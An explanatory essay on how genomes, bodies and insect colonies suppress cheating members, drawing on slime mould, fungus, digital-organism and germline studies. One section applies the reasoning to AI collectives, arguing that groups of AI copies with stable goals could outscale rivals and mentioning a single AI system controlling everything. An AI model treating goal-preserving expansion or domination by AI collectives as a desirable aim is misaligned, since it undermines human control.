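# How organisms and insect colonies suppress cheaters, and whether AI collectives with stable goals would gain the same advantage

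## Cheaters, collectives and the argument about AI

In evolutionary biology, a collective is any group of parts that acts or reproduces as a unit, such as a genome, a body or an insect colony. A cheater is a part, such as a gene, a cell or a worker, that reproduces more or gains resources at the expense of the whole. Biologists use the word for an effect on reproduction, and it implies no intention. Cheaters arise in collectives of every kind, and the collectives that have lasted suppress them. Since at least 2010, a few writers have applied this reasoning to groups of AI systems, arguing that groups whose members keep the same goals would have the fewest cheaters and would therefore outcompete other groups.

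Cancer is the clearest example of cheating within a body. Normal cells divide when a tissue needs new cells and die when they are badly damaged. Cancer cells keep dividing. According to Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It*, they also resist cell death, hide from the immune system and grow extra blood vessels that bring them more nutrients than their neighbours get. Their descendants multiply while the body's chance of survival falls.

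In a beehive, the cheater is a worker that lays eggs. A honeybee colony has one queen, who lays nearly all the eggs, and thousands of workers, her daughters, who gather food and tend the young. Workers do not mate, but they can still lay unfertilised eggs, which in bees develop into males. A worker that lays eggs gains sons, but they take the place of sons the queen would have had, and the worker has less energy left to maintain the colony.

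### Two levels of selection

A cheater does well against its neighbours, while a group full of cheaters does badly against other groups. Natural selection therefore pulls in two directions at once. Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist, put both pulls into one formula in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2003). In its barest form it reads

w = (z / z̄) × (1 − z̄)

Here w is an individual's reproductive success, z is how hard it competes for a share of the group's resources, on a scale from 0 to 1, and z̄ is the average z in its group. The first factor is the individual's share compared with that of an average member. The second is the group's total output, which shrinks as members spend more of their effort competing with one another.

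In a large group where everyone competes at a level of 0.2, each member's success is 0.8. A member that competes at 0.4 gets twice the average share, so its success is 1.6. But if everyone competes at 0.6, each member's success is only 0.4. Within any group, members do better by competing harder than the others, but groups whose members compete less do better than groups whose members compete more.

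Which pull is stronger depends on who lives with whom. If groups form at random, a cheater is as likely as anyone to have cooperative neighbours to exploit. If members of a group tend to carry the same genes, cheaters mostly live with other cheaters and share the damage. Biologists measure this with relatedness, r, which is how much more likely two individuals are to share a gene than two drawn at random from the population. It is 1 for clones, 0 for strangers, and 1/2 for full siblings in animals that inherit as humans do. In Frank's model, if nothing holds competition down, selection moves the level of competition, z, to 1 − r, and each member's success is r. Clones therefore don't compete and reach the full output of 1, while strangers compete until their output is 0.

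The same quantity appears in the best-known result of the field, the rule of the British biologist William Hamilton. Selection favours a costly act of help when

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the one it helps, both counted in offspring, and r is the relatedness between the two. Suppose that an animal gives up one offspring of its own, and that its help lets another animal raise three more. If the other is a full sibling, rb is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, and genes for helping spread. If the other is a half-sibling, with a relatedness of 1/4, rb is 0.75 and they do not. Between clones any help pays that gives more than it costs.

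### Major evolutionary transitions

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed that a small number of "major transitions" account for the main steps in the history of life. At each one, individuals that could replicate on their own joined into a larger unit. Genes formed genomes, and two kinds of simple cell, an archaeon and a bacterium, formed the complex cell from which animals and plants descend. Later, cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies in which most members leave reproduction to a queen.

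*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) sets two conditions for such a transition. First, the members must depend on one another, in that they can replicate only as part of the larger unit. Second, conflict within the group must be so slight that biologists can treat the group as a single organism that maximises its own reproduction. Honeybees, leaf-cutter ants and the more specialised termites meet both conditions. Slime moulds meet neither, since their cells can live alone for many generations and cheaters do well among them. By this account, humans also meet neither, despite how much they cooperate.

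Satisfying Hamilton's rule is therefore not enough to remove conflict from a group. The rule gives the condition under which help spreads, but helpers can still be in conflict. West and colleagues ask when that conflict disappears, and they compare a helper's relatedness to the young it could help to raise with its relatedness to its own offspring. Where the two are equal, selection favours whatever produces the most young, regardless of whose they are. This holds in a group of clones, where both are 1, and in a family whose parents mate with each other for life, where a full sibling and a child are each related to the helper by 1/2. (The calculation is more complicated for bees and ants, whose males come from unfertilised eggs.) The historical record fits this account. Obligate multicellularity, which an organism cannot abandon, has evolved only where daughter cells stay together after division,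 so that the group is a clone. Insect colonies with workers have evolved only where offspring stayed to help a parent that was either asexual or paired for life. A larger benefit from cooperation cannot make up for lower relatedness here, because it makes help worth more without removing the conflict.

Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, extends the series beyond biology. He compares nation states with bodies and asks whether the process will end in a world government or in a single AI system that controls everything. He also notes that the comparison is weak in one respect, because people in a state keep competing with one another in markets and elections, while the cells of a body mostly carry out instructions in their shared DNA.

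### Shared descent and enforcement

Collectives suppress cheaters through shared descent and enforcement. When the members of a group are clones or close kin, a cheater takes from neighbours that carry its own genes, so cheating does those genes little good. Enforcement is any action by other members that stops a cheater from gaining by cheating. Biologists call it policing when the enforcers are the cheater's peers, as when honeybee workers eat eggs laid by other workers.

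Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, raised the problem for the earliest stage of life, when small replicating molecules first gathered into cells. A parasite among them could have taken the benefits of the group and contributed nothing, and it would have outcompeted the rest. His later paper gives the model in full. Members of a group can now pay to police one another. Suppose that they police so thoroughly that they divide everything equally. Competing harder then brings nothing, the group reaches its full output, and each member ends up with 1 − c, where c is the cost of the policing. Without policing, as above, each ends up with r. Policing can get started when

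r < 1 − c

If the fitness loss from policing is 0.3, policing spreads among full siblings, whose relatedness of 0.5 is below the threshold of 0.7, but not among clones, whose relatedness is 1. Contrary to a common intuition, enforcement evolves most easily where kinship is weak, because close relatives already restrain themselves and have little left to gain from it.

Real clones do not stay identical. Cells mutate as they divide, and a mutant cell in a body may gain by cheating cells that are no longer its exact copies. *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019) emphasises this problem and finds that groups based on shared descent also have enforcement. Animals, with their many defences against cancer, are the clearest case. The review defines enforcement as an action that evolves at least in part to reduce selfish behaviour within an alliance,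 and divides it into two kinds. In partner choice, a member interacts less with selfish partners and more with cooperative ones. In partner manipulation, it changes how its partners behave, as when workers of the ant *Dinoponera quadriceps* physically hold down a nestmate that is challenging the breeding female.

Cooperation between unrelated partners depends more on enforcement. Fig trees depend on small wasps for pollination, and the wasps lay their eggs in the figs. A tree can abort a fig that holds the young of a wasp that brought no pollen. Ågren and colleagues report that the fig species that do this most readily have the most reliable pollinators. We would expect this pattern if enforcement produced the cooperation, though a comparison between species cannot by itself rule out other differences between them. Their mathematical models also help explain why enforcement should be common.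 In the model of early replicators, living in the same cell produces little cooperation by itself, since each molecule still gains by copying itself faster than its neighbours. But sharing a cell is enough to make enforcement worthwhile, and cooperation can then rise to a high level.

Researchers disagree about how much of the history of life each mechanism explains. West and colleagues give enforcement a limited role in the transitions within a species, because groups of clones and families with faithful parents had little conflict to suppress. They add that complete enforcement is hard to evolve, since each increase tends to bring less benefit than the last. They treat policing in bees, ants and wasps as the important exception. Ågren and colleagues consider enforcement central at every level of life. Much of the disagreement arises because West and colleagues ask which groups became a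 new kind of organism, while Ågren and colleagues ask what maintains cooperation in groups of any kind, including partnerships that never became organisms. Ågren and colleagues also accept that close kinship was present at the origin of bodies and of worker castes.

The two groups disagree, however, about the bobtail squid, which houses glowing bacteria in a light organ. Each generation of squid takes up its bacteria from the sea instead of inheriting them, and the squid eliminates bacteria that fail to glow. Ågren and colleagues think this shows that enforcement alone can make an alliance as cooperative as a single organism. West and colleagues list the partnership among those that have not made a major transition, and doubt that such sanctions can suppress competition enough to produce one.

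### The argument about AI

Groups of AI systems raise the same questions because an operator can store a system's state as a template and make any number of copies from it, which begin as alike as the cells of a young embryo. As the copies work on different tasks and learn different things, their goals may change. Goal drift is a change in the goals of an agent, or of its successors, that the agent did not endorse under its earlier goals. A collective can spend resources on preventing drift, for instance by testing its members or by often replacing them with fresh copies. A drift-tolerant collective does not spend resources on keeping its successors' goals the same as its own.

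In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman made a version of the argument about software copies of human brains. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Beren Millidge made another about AI minds that merge into larger ones. The general argument has four steps.

1. Stable goals mean fewer internal cheaters. A copy that still aims at what the collective aims at has no reason to divert resources to ends of its own.
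2. Fewer cheaters allow larger scale. A group that cannot trust its members has to pay for supervision, audits and punishment, and the bill grows as the group does. A group with few cheaters can keep adding members after its rivals have had to stop.
3. Larger scale wins. The bigger collective can divide its work more finely, gather more resources and outbid or overpower smaller ones.
4. Drift-tolerant rivals cannot get the same result another way. No substitute for stable goals holds cheaters down as well at the same size and at a bearable cost.

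Collectives that preserve their goals would then outcompete the rest. In this argument, shared goals play the role that shared genes play in biology, and step one corresponds to shared descent. Having "the same goals" has to mean wanting the same outcomes. Two copies that each care only about their own survival have goals that match word for word, but they want different outcomes and will fight if there is only one computer left to run on.

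The conclusion depends on the fourth step as much as the other three, because a rival with a good substitute could grow just as large. Enforcement is one possible substitute. The economist Robin Hanson also proposed property rights, contracts and trade in his reply to Shulman, *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. These already let people with different values work together.

"Stable goals" in step one can also mean two things. It can mean synchrony, where members that exist at the same time share the same goals, whatever their ancestors' goals were. It can also mean goal fidelity, where each generation of agents accurately preserves the goals of the previous one.

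A collective can have synchrony without goal fidelity. Imagine a firm that runs a thousand copies of one AI system. At the end of each month it picks the copy that did the best work, makes it the template for the next thousand and deletes the others. Shulman suggests a procedure of this kind as a way to raise productivity. In January the template weights speed and accuracy 50 to 50. Each month, the copy that gets the most work done happens to weight speed two points more than its template did, and the next thousand copies inherit that shift. After twelve rounds the balance is 74 to 26. All thousand copies agree exactly at the start of every month, yet the copies of the following January have goals that the original template would not have endorsed, and nobody in the firm decided on the change. Rebuilding the template every week would give the copies less time to grow apart, but their shared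 goals could drift as freely as before.

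## Bodies that start from one cell: slime moulds and fungi

Almost every animal and plant begins life as one cell, a stage biologists call a single-cell bottleneck. Regrowing a body each generation takes time and food, and a leading explanation of why so many species do it anyway is that it keeps cheaters from accumulating.

### How the bottleneck works

Some organisms reproduce through spores, each of which is a single cell. A mutation in one cell of the growing body can turn that cell and its descendants into cheaters, which do less of the work of maintaining the body and take more than their share of places among the spores. Some spores therefore carry the mutation. Because each spore founds a new body alone, a spore with the mutation grows into a body in which every cell cheats, while a spore without it grows into a body with no cheaters.

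As Jahan, Larsen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Group Maintenance in Aggregative Multicellularity*, the mutant therefore gains from cheating for only one generation, then produces offspring that are at a disadvantage because they consist entirely of cheating cells. Relatedness within each new body returns to 1, and selection acts on differences between whole bodies.

The bottleneck does not preserve the original genes. A mutant founder passes its mutation to every cell of the new body, which is then as uniform as any other. The mutation disappears only if bodies that carry it do worse than bodies without it, so a mutation that does no harm in a uniform body can spread freely. In the previous section's terms, the bottleneck provides synchrony but not fidelity. The same is true of refreshing a group of AI copies from one template.

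### Slime moulds, which gather

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a slime mould that lives in soil, forms its body by gathering existing cells. The amoebae live alone and eat bacteria. When the food runs out, about 10,000 of them crawl together into a mound, which becomes a slug a few millimetres long that moves toward heat and light. When the slug stops, roughly the front fifth of its cells die and form a stiff stalk. The others climb the stalk and turn into spores, which can then reach new places. The stalk and spores together are called a fruiting body.

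An amoeba that dies in the stalk leaves no descendants, so a mutation that keeps cells out of the stalk has an advantage whenever other cells are there to build it. Soon after they began working with the species in 1998, the biologists Joan Strassmann and David Queller mixed pairs of wild clones and found that some clones supplied more than their share of the spores, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* (2011). Queller suggests that a mutation might do this by making a cell less sticky, so that it slides to the back of the slug, where the spores form. Strassmann adds that a cell that is too slippery falls off the slug.

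Facultative cheaters can still form a normal fruiting body when they are alone, while obligate cheaters can reproduce only by exploiting others. If obligate cheaters took over a population, no cells would be left to build the stalks.

Queller, Strassmann and their co-workers first measured how closely related the cells in wild fruiting bodies are. For *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba* (Gilbert, Foster and colleagues, 2007), they collected fruiting bodies in Virginia, mostly from deer dung, and compared their DNA. In one sample, 68 of 88 bodies appeared to contain a single clone, which put average relatedness at 0.86 or more. In a second sample, they tested 1,039 spores individually and found a single clone in 69 of 75 bodies. Average relatedness in that sample was 0.975.

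Jahan and colleagues describe how the cells that gather can end up so closely related. Amoebae divide into identical daughters and do not travel far, so when they starve, their nearest neighbours are usually from the same clone. In laboratory populations of *D. discoideum*, a gap of a couple of millimetres between the founding spores was enough to produce patches of close kin. Amoebae also carry surface proteins that bind best to matching versions on other cells. In some related species this sorts the clones into mostly separate bodies, but in *D. discoideum* the sorting is weak, and slugs that have separated can later fuse.

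Gilbert and colleagues then tested how much relatedness it takes to stop an obligate cheater, using a mutant that lacks a working copy of the gene *fbxA*. Mixed with normal amoebae, the mutant produced more than its share of the spores at every starting frequency tested, up to 75%, but alone it produced few or none. They multiplied its advantage within a mixture by the mixture's spore output, which falls as the mutant's share rises, and found that the mutant could invade a population only if relatedness was below about 0.25. While a mutant is rare in the population, its relatedness to its group equals its share of the group, so it loses once mutants make up about a quarter or more of the group. Relatedness in the wild is far above that threshold.

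The same reasoning covers cheaters in general. Take a cheater that never enters the stalk, in a species where 25% of cells normally do. In a mixed fruiting body all its cells become spores, against 75% for the others, so it produces a third more spores per cell. If 77% of fruiting bodies contain one clone, as in the first sample, a rare cheater finds others to exploit only 23% of the time. Its average gain is 0.23 × 1/3, or about 8%. The other 77% of the time it has to fruit alone, and the gain disappears if this cuts its output by more than about 10%. Allowing for sampling error, Gilbert and colleagues estimated that such a cheater could still spread if fruiting alone cut its output by up to about 17%. The *fbxA* mutant, which loses nearly everything when it fruits alone, is far beyond that limit. Gilbert and colleagues also grew 3,316 spores from 95 wild fruiting bodies, and every one developed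 normally. This search would have missed a cheater that never got into a fruiting body, but such a strain would not have been exploiting others.

### Thirty-one rounds among strangers

That study measured wild amoebae and one known mutant. Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick, Sara Fox, Strassmann and Queller tested whether cheaters would evolve if kinship were low, in an experiment published in 2011. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (Walker, Sherpa and colleagues, 2023) describes the design. The 2011 team started 24 lines from one laboratory clone. In each round they spread a million spores on a plate and let them hatch, feed and form fruiting bodies. They then collected the spores, mixed them thoroughly and spread another million. After the mixing, a new mutant almost always had neighbours without its mutation. The lines went through 31 rounds, or about 290 cell generations.

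By the end, 19 of the 24 lines cheated their own ancestor when mixed with it. On average, 31% of the clones in a line could no longer form a fruiting body alone, and in the worst line 69% could not. No such clones were present at the start. Of the small number tested against the ancestor, three quarters were cheaters. As their share of a mixture rose, its spore production fell rapidly.

These clones might have spread for some other reason, such as eating faster. To check this, Walker and colleagues grew nine control lines. They mixed these at every round too, but moved them to a fresh plate every 48 hours, before the amoebae could starve and gather, so the lines had nothing to gain from cheating in a fruiting body. After 30 rounds, none of about 2,000 clones had lost the ability to fruit, although about 3% formed misshapen bodies. The comparison is imperfect because the control lines descended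 from wild strains, not from the laboratory clone, but the difference is large. Walker and colleagues also sequenced the 24 original lines and found that 14 of them had mutations in the same gene, *grlG*, which is very unlikely to happen by chance and points to selection.

Relatedness can also affect which clones win without cheating being the cause. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) mixed eight wild clones of the same species and let them compete for ten social generations. At high relatedness one clone took over in all twelve populations, while at low relatedness three clones dominated in all twelve. Cheating did not account for the difference. A change that follows a drop in relatedness is therefore not proof of cheating, so the test against the ancestor is essential to the 2011 result.

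### How many cheaters a body carries

The second part of the 2011 study measured how often cheaters arise. The team grew 90 lines of amoebae for almost 1,000 generations, repeatedly moving one randomly picked amoeba from each colony to a new plate to found the next. The amoebae never formed fruiting bodies during the experiment, so selection did not remove mutants that had lost the ability. Even so, none of the 90 lines lost it.

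We can use this to estimate how many cheaters a body contains. The experiment gave about 90 × 1,000 = 90,000 chances for the ability to fruit to break. If it broke more often than about once in 30,000 cell generations, the team would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a case. Take that rate as the worst possibility, and imagine a body of a billion cells. One cell becomes a billion in 30 rounds of division. If cheaters divide no faster than other cells, their share of the finished body is

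30 × 1/30,000 = 1/1,000

which is about a million cells.

Suppose this body now reproduces through single-celled spores, and cheaters are a third more likely than other cells to become spores. Of every 1,000 new bodies, one or two will start from a cheater. Those bodies cannot fruit, so they leave no offspring. All the others start with no cheaters, grow to a billion cells, and again end up with one cheater in 1,000, so the share stays the same from one generation of bodies to the next.

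If the spores mix before each new round, as in the 2011 experiment, cheaters from one round carry over to the next. Each round, mutation adds another 0.1% of cheaters, and then the ratio of cheaters to cooperators grows by a third. At these rates, cheaters would make up half of the population after about 19 rounds.

Body size has surprisingly little effect on the share of cheaters. A body a million times larger needs only 20 more rounds of division, which raises the share from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 600. The 2011 team considered colonies as large as a fruit fly, a human, an elephant and a blue whale, and Washington University in St. Louis reports that cheaters would not bring down even the largest if each new colony started from one amoeba. The team calculated that amoebae starting from a single cell can divide for 100 generations or more before cooperation collapses. The comparison with real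 animals is limited, however, because many of a whale's cells keep dividing throughout its life, and some mutants divide faster than their neighbours, as in cancer.

The estimate also covers only mutations that destroy the ability to fruit. Facultative cheaters are probably much more common. Walker and colleagues cite a search of mutant amoebae that found more than 100 genes whose loss seems to produce them. Because these cheaters can still fruit without other strains, a bottleneck does not remove them, but they also do not threaten the body's ability to function.

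### A fungus with and without fusion

*Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* (Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen, 2016) compared evolution at high and low relatedness under otherwise equal conditions, which neither part of the 2011 study did. It used the mould *Neurospora crassa*, which grows as a network of branching threads. When two compatible colonies meet, their threads fuse, and nuclei, which hold the cell's DNA, can move from one colony to the other. The cooperators and cheaters in this fungus are therefore mainly its nuclei.

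The researchers grew eight lines of a normal strain, which can fuse, and eight lines of a mutant strain that cannot, each in its own tube. Every three or four days they washed out the spores and spread 1% of them over fresh medium, densely enough that the young colonies soon touched. In the normal strain, the colonies merged into one that all the nuclei shared. In the mutant strain, each spore grew into a separate colony whose nuclei were clones, with a relatedness of 1 except for new mutations. The researchers did not quantify relatedness in the fusing lines, but it started high, since each line came from a single spore, and fell as mutations built up in the shared colony.

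After 31 transfers, or about 205 generations, spore production had not changed significantly in the lines that could not fuse. It had fallen in all eight lines that could fuse, to about a third of the ancestor's on average. Each of these eight contained at least one new type that produced few spores when grown alone. When the researchers mixed these low-yield types with the ancestor, one part to nine, most increased their share, mainly by lowering the ancestor's output. Their own output rose little. Two of these cheaters lost their advantage when mixed with an ancestor they could not fuse with.

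In both treatments every colony began as a single spore, so all sixteen lines went through a single-cell bottleneck at each transfer. The fusing lines lost the bottleneck's benefit within days, because their colonies merged before they reproduced. To control cheaters, a body has to start from one cell and stay separate from other bodies until it reproduces. Wild strains of the fungus have a defence that this experiment removed: they carry many different recognition genes, and if two strains do not match, their fused cells die.

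Low-yield types also appeared in three of the eight lines that could not fuse, making up 4%, 12% and 48% of the spores after 31 transfers and 10%, 28% and 53% after 41. Bastiaans and colleagues suggest that these types live on enzymes and other substances that leak from neighbouring colonies, but they did not test whether the types gain an advantage in competition. Even so, the average yield of the non-fusing lines held up.

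When the researchers continued the fusing lines to 41 transfers, cheaters replaced the cooperators in only one line. In six of the others, the cheaters' share fell. The researchers examined one of these six more closely and found that its cheaters had an advantage only while they were rare. The cooperators may also have evolved some resistance. In this experiment, low relatedness usually caused a large and lasting loss of output, but not collapse.

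### The comparison across species

Experiments of this kind follow one species for a few hundred generations. Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013), in *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity*, looked for the effect across 168 existing species, from bacteria to dogs. In 149 of these, bodies form when daughter cells stay together, nearly always after a single-cell stage. In the other 19, bodies form when separate cells gather. The statistical analysis allowed for shared ancestry, since related species resemble one another anyway.

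This is the evidence for the previous section's claim that obligate multicellularity evolved only in clonal groups. It evolved in 9 of the 12 lineages whose cells stay together and in none of the 5 whose cells gather. Species with clonal bodies also have about six times as many types of cell and are about twice as likely to have sterile cells, which give up reproduction as the stalk cells do. Clonal bodies contained about 100 times as many cells, and among species with sterile cells, the sterile share was about three times as high in clonal bodies, but neither difference was statistically significant. Multicellular life that forms by gathering has arisen only a few times, so the data cannot settle either point.

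Fisher and colleagues inferred relatedness from the way bodies form and did not measure it. Cells that gather can be very close kin, as the deer dung showed. The researchers take this as a sign of how much relatedness matters, since even a small shortfall goes with a simpler body. But where relatedness is 0.975, selection favours helping if the benefit exceeds the cost by just under 3%. It's hard to believe that this margin alone has kept slime moulds from evolving more kinds of cell, even if the average hides a minority of mixed bodies with more conflict. Growth from one cell may also matter in another way, and Fisher and colleagues suggest that cells with a shared history of development may find it easier to coordinate. In their view this does not compete with relatedness as an explanation, because it concerns what cells are able to do and not what selection favours. Their comparison can't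 separate the two effects, however, because the same life cycle produces both.

### What the experiments leave open

None of these studies measured the disadvantage of starting again from one cell. In the fungus experiment, colonies in both treatments began as single spores. The disadvantage could be large. A slime mould that had to grow its 10,000 cells from one would need more than 13 rounds of division and enough bacteria to feed them. But the amoebae build their body when the bacteria have run out, by gathering cells that already exist.

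Groups that grow only by cell division can miss the benefits of joining with other groups. Driscoll and Travisano (2017), in *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence*, selected yeast for larger size, and the yeast evolved clusters of cells that stay attached after division. These clusters also joined into larger groups, which did better than clusters that remained alone. Fast-growing single cells persisted in the larger groups and exploited them, but under those conditions the benefit of size outweighed the harm from these free-riders.

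The studies also do not establish why the bottleneck first evolved. Bastiaans and colleagues note that a single cell travels easily, so early organisms may have passed through a single-cell stage because it helped them disperse. *Multicellularity in animals*, a 2022 paper on conflict within bodies, adds that a body built from scratch in each generation is easier to redesign, and that all its cells inherit any improvement. Control of cheaters may have been a by-product that later allowed bodies to become larger and more complex.

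Finally, a bottleneck acts between generations, so it doesn't stop a mutant from spreading within the body where it arises. How far the mutant spreads depends heavily on when the mutation occurs. A mutation in one cell of a four-cell embryo ends up in about a quarter of the adult's cells, and if those cells also produce more than their share of the eggs or sperm, a large part of the next generation will start from cheaters. Many animals limit this spread by setting their reproductive cells aside early in development.

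## Animals that set their germ cells aside

In a mouse embryo about six and a half days old, a small group of cells becomes the source of all the animal's future eggs or sperm. These cells and their descendants are the germline. The other cells form the soma, the rest of the body. Biologists call this early separation germline sequestration. It limits what a mutant cell can gain within one body.

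### How sequestration works

Species set their germ cells aside at different times. In the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, two germline cells are set aside after four rounds of cell division, marked by molecules that the mother placed unevenly in the egg. In humans this happens several weeks after fertilisation, later than in the worm but long before the body needs eggs or sperm.

Researchers have tested how strict the separation is by removing the cells that would have formed the germline from eight-cell worm embryos and 16-cell sea urchin embryos. *Multicellularity in animals* reports that the embryos developed normally, but their ovaries and testes contained no eggs or sperm because no other cells had replaced the ones removed. Mice cannot replace a lost germline either.

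A mutation in a mouse's skin cell may make the cell multiply, and may even kill the mouse, but the mouse's young cannot inherit the mutation. The cell can pass on its genes only indirectly, by helping to keep the body healthy while the germ cells, which carry nearly the same genes, reproduce.

Suppose an animal can form eggs from any cell of its adult body. It grows through 30 rounds of division, and one cell mutates at the tenth round, when there are 1,024 cells. If the mutant's lineage grows 10% faster per round than the others, its share of the body rises almost sevenfold over the remaining 20 rounds, and about 1 egg in 150 carries the mutation. If the animal had instead set its germline aside at the fourth round, a body cell with the same mutation would multiply just as fast, but none of the eggs would carry it.

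Mutations in the germline itself can still pass to offspring, so the number of times germ cells divide also matters. In humans, the cells that give rise to eggs divide about 30 times, while cells in the gut or blood may divide hundreds or thousands of times. *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline* (Radzvilavicius, Hadjivasiliou and colleagues, 2016) gives these figures and also reports that the sperm lineage has gone through about 30 divisions by puberty but about 400 by the age of 30.

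Starting from a single cell gives a new body synchrony. Setting germ cells aside makes inheritance somewhat more faithful, because fewer of the changes that occur during a lifetime reach the next generation. The equivalent for AI systems would be to make every new copy from a stored template rather than from a copy that has been at work.

### The case for cheater suppression

In 1987 the biologist Leo Buss argued that animals came to set their germ cells aside early because of conflict among cells. If many cell lineages in an early animal could still become eggs or sperm, a mutation that made one lineage commit to the germline sooner would pass to the offspring and be present in all their cells. As long as early commitment did little other harm, the germline would close earlier and earlier, and mutant cells that arose later in development could no longer become eggs or sperm.

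Starting in 1996, the evolutionary biologist Richard Michod developed the idea in mathematical models of what he called conflict mediation. Such models follow two genes. Mutations in the first damage cooperation among the body's cells, and the second controls how often the germline divides or mutates. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014), a version of the second gene that sets the germline aside earlier can spread even if it lowers fitness in other ways, provided the risk of destructive mutations is high enough.

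A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Let u be the chance that a germline cell acquires a destructive mutation at each division, and n the number of divisions before it forms an egg. The share of undamaged eggs is

(1 − u)ⁿ

With u at 1 in 1,000, this is about 97% after 30 divisions and 99% after 10. Selection would therefore favour a gene that cut the number of divisions from 30 to 10 if it reduced the animal's offspring by less than about 2%. The calculation is the same whether the mutation makes cells cheat or only impairs them. Cheating strengthens the case for early sequestration, because a mutant lineage that grows faster damages more eggs, but protection against ordinary harmful mutations would favour it too.

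Radzvilavicius and colleagues also doubt that cheating was the main cause, because most animals already start from one cell, which limits a cheater's gains to one generation. They conclude that competition among cells could have produced the germline only under very restricted conditions, if at all.

Another difficulty is that the first animals probably had few cells, which left little opportunity for mutations before they reproduced. *Multicellularity in animals* proposes that germ cells and body cells first specialised because this made the group more productive, and that selection against cheaters later moved the separation to an earlier stage of development as larger bodies evolved. *Volvox* and related green algae illustrate the gain in productivity. Their cells cannot swim and reproduce at the same time for long. Every cell in *Gonium* has to switch between the two tasks, whereas *Volvox*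 forms larger groups in which some cells swim and others reproduce.

### Keeping the genome away from dirty work

Producing energy and building proteins generates chemicals that can damage a cell's DNA. According to the "dirty work" hypothesis, the soma does this work so that the germline can keep its DNA undamaged. Goldsby and colleagues tested whether such a trade-off is enough to produce a soma, using small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and evolve.

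Each program acted as a cell, and up to 25 of them formed a body. The cells earned resources by performing logical operations, and when a body had collected enough, the software picked one of its eligible cells at random to found a new body. The new body replaced another in a world that held 400. Most operations could mutate the cell that performed them. At the start every cell could become a founder, but a mutation could add an instruction that made a cell and all its descendants ineligible to found a body.

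When work caused no mutations, few cells gave up reproduction. At a moderate risk of mutation (0.075% per program position for each operation), an average of 72% of cells gave it up across 30 runs, and these cells performed 99% of the hazardous work. At much higher risks the proportion fell again, because a cell that did any hazardous work destroyed its own program. In all the lineages that evolved a soma, some cells first took on most of the work while they could still found new bodies, and only later lost that ability. Spreading the damage evenly among the eligible cells removed the benefit of this first step, and only 6% of cells then gave up reproduction.

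Goldsby and colleagues then created cheaters by deleting, in some cells, the instruction that blocked reproduction. The cheaters became more common at first because they could again be chosen as founders, but they died out because the bodies they founded passed on more damage. Starting each body from a single cell helped by weakening selection within bodies. The experiment shows that the trade-off is enough to produce a soma, but not that it did so in the ancestors of animals. The trade-off also better explains why germ cells and body cells differ than why they separate so early in some animals.

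The male germline is well protected from mutation even though its cells keep dividing. Neville, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sperm sequencing reveals extensive positive selection in the male germline*, found that blood accumulated single-letter mutations 7.6 times as fast as sperm from the same men, per unit of DNA. Constant cell division in the testes is therefore less of a problem for explanations based on protection than it seemed.

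### The quality of mitochondria

Radzvilavicius and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy. Mitochondria have a small genome of their own, which animals usually inherit from the mother alone. In the researchers' model, a cell with M mitochondria, m of them mutant, has a fitness of

1 − (m / M)²

so a few mutants do little damage and many do a lot. A cell with 20% mutants loses 4% of its fitness, and a cell with 60% loses 36%.

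At each division the cell doubles its mitochondria and shares them at random between its daughters. One daughter may receive more mutant mitochondria than the other, and after many divisions some cells carry far fewer mutants than the original cell did. An animal that forms its eggs late therefore produces more varied eggs, including some with very few mutants, and natural selection can remove the offspring with the most. But each division also adds copying errors, so setting germ cells aside early reduces the errors but leaves less variety among the eggs.

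Early sequestration is better when copying errors are common compared with damage that occurs whether or not cells divide, and late formation of eggs is better when they are rare. In the model, having more kinds of tissue did not favour early sequestration, which is surprising if it evolved to make complex bodies possible.

The prediction matches a broad pattern. In mammals, which set germ cells aside early, mitochondrial DNA changes 10 to 50 times as fast as nuclear DNA, but in plants, corals and sponges, which appear not to, it changes at least 10 times more slowly than nuclear DNA. Tube anemones, which are related to corals, have fast-evolving mitochondrial DNA, and their larvae already have gonads, which suggests that they set germ cells aside early. The model may also explain why a human fetus makes more than 6 million egg precursors and loses over 90% of them by puberty, since the extra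 divisions restore variety among the eggs.

Radzvilavicius and colleagues used mutation rates much higher than natural ones in their model to keep the computation manageable. A version with a longer life cycle gave the same pattern at rates about a hundred times lower. The model also left out selection among the mitochondria inside a cell. Colnaghi, Pomiankowski and Lane (2021), two of whom had worked on the earlier model, used realistic rates for mice and humans in *The need for high-quality oocyte mitochondria at extreme ploidy* and concluded that this selection is important for the quality of mammalian eggs.

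### Animals and plants that leave the route open

Many animals do not set their germ cells aside early, and if early sequestration were needed to control cheating, these animals should have many cheaters. Only a few major groups separate germ cells strictly and early, including vertebrates, molluscs and the group that contains insects and roundworms. Throughout life, sponges, flatworms and the small freshwater polyp *Hydra* keep stem cells that can become either body or germ cells, and some starfish can regrow lost gonads.

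*Multicellularity in animals* nevertheless finds few examples of cellular cheating other than cancer, mostly in species whose bodies can fuse. The clearest case is *Botryllus*, a colonial sea squirt. After two colonies fuse, some strains stop contributing to the shared body and survive only in its blood-borne stem cells and gonads. As in the fungus experiments, cheating arises when cells from different founders share a body.

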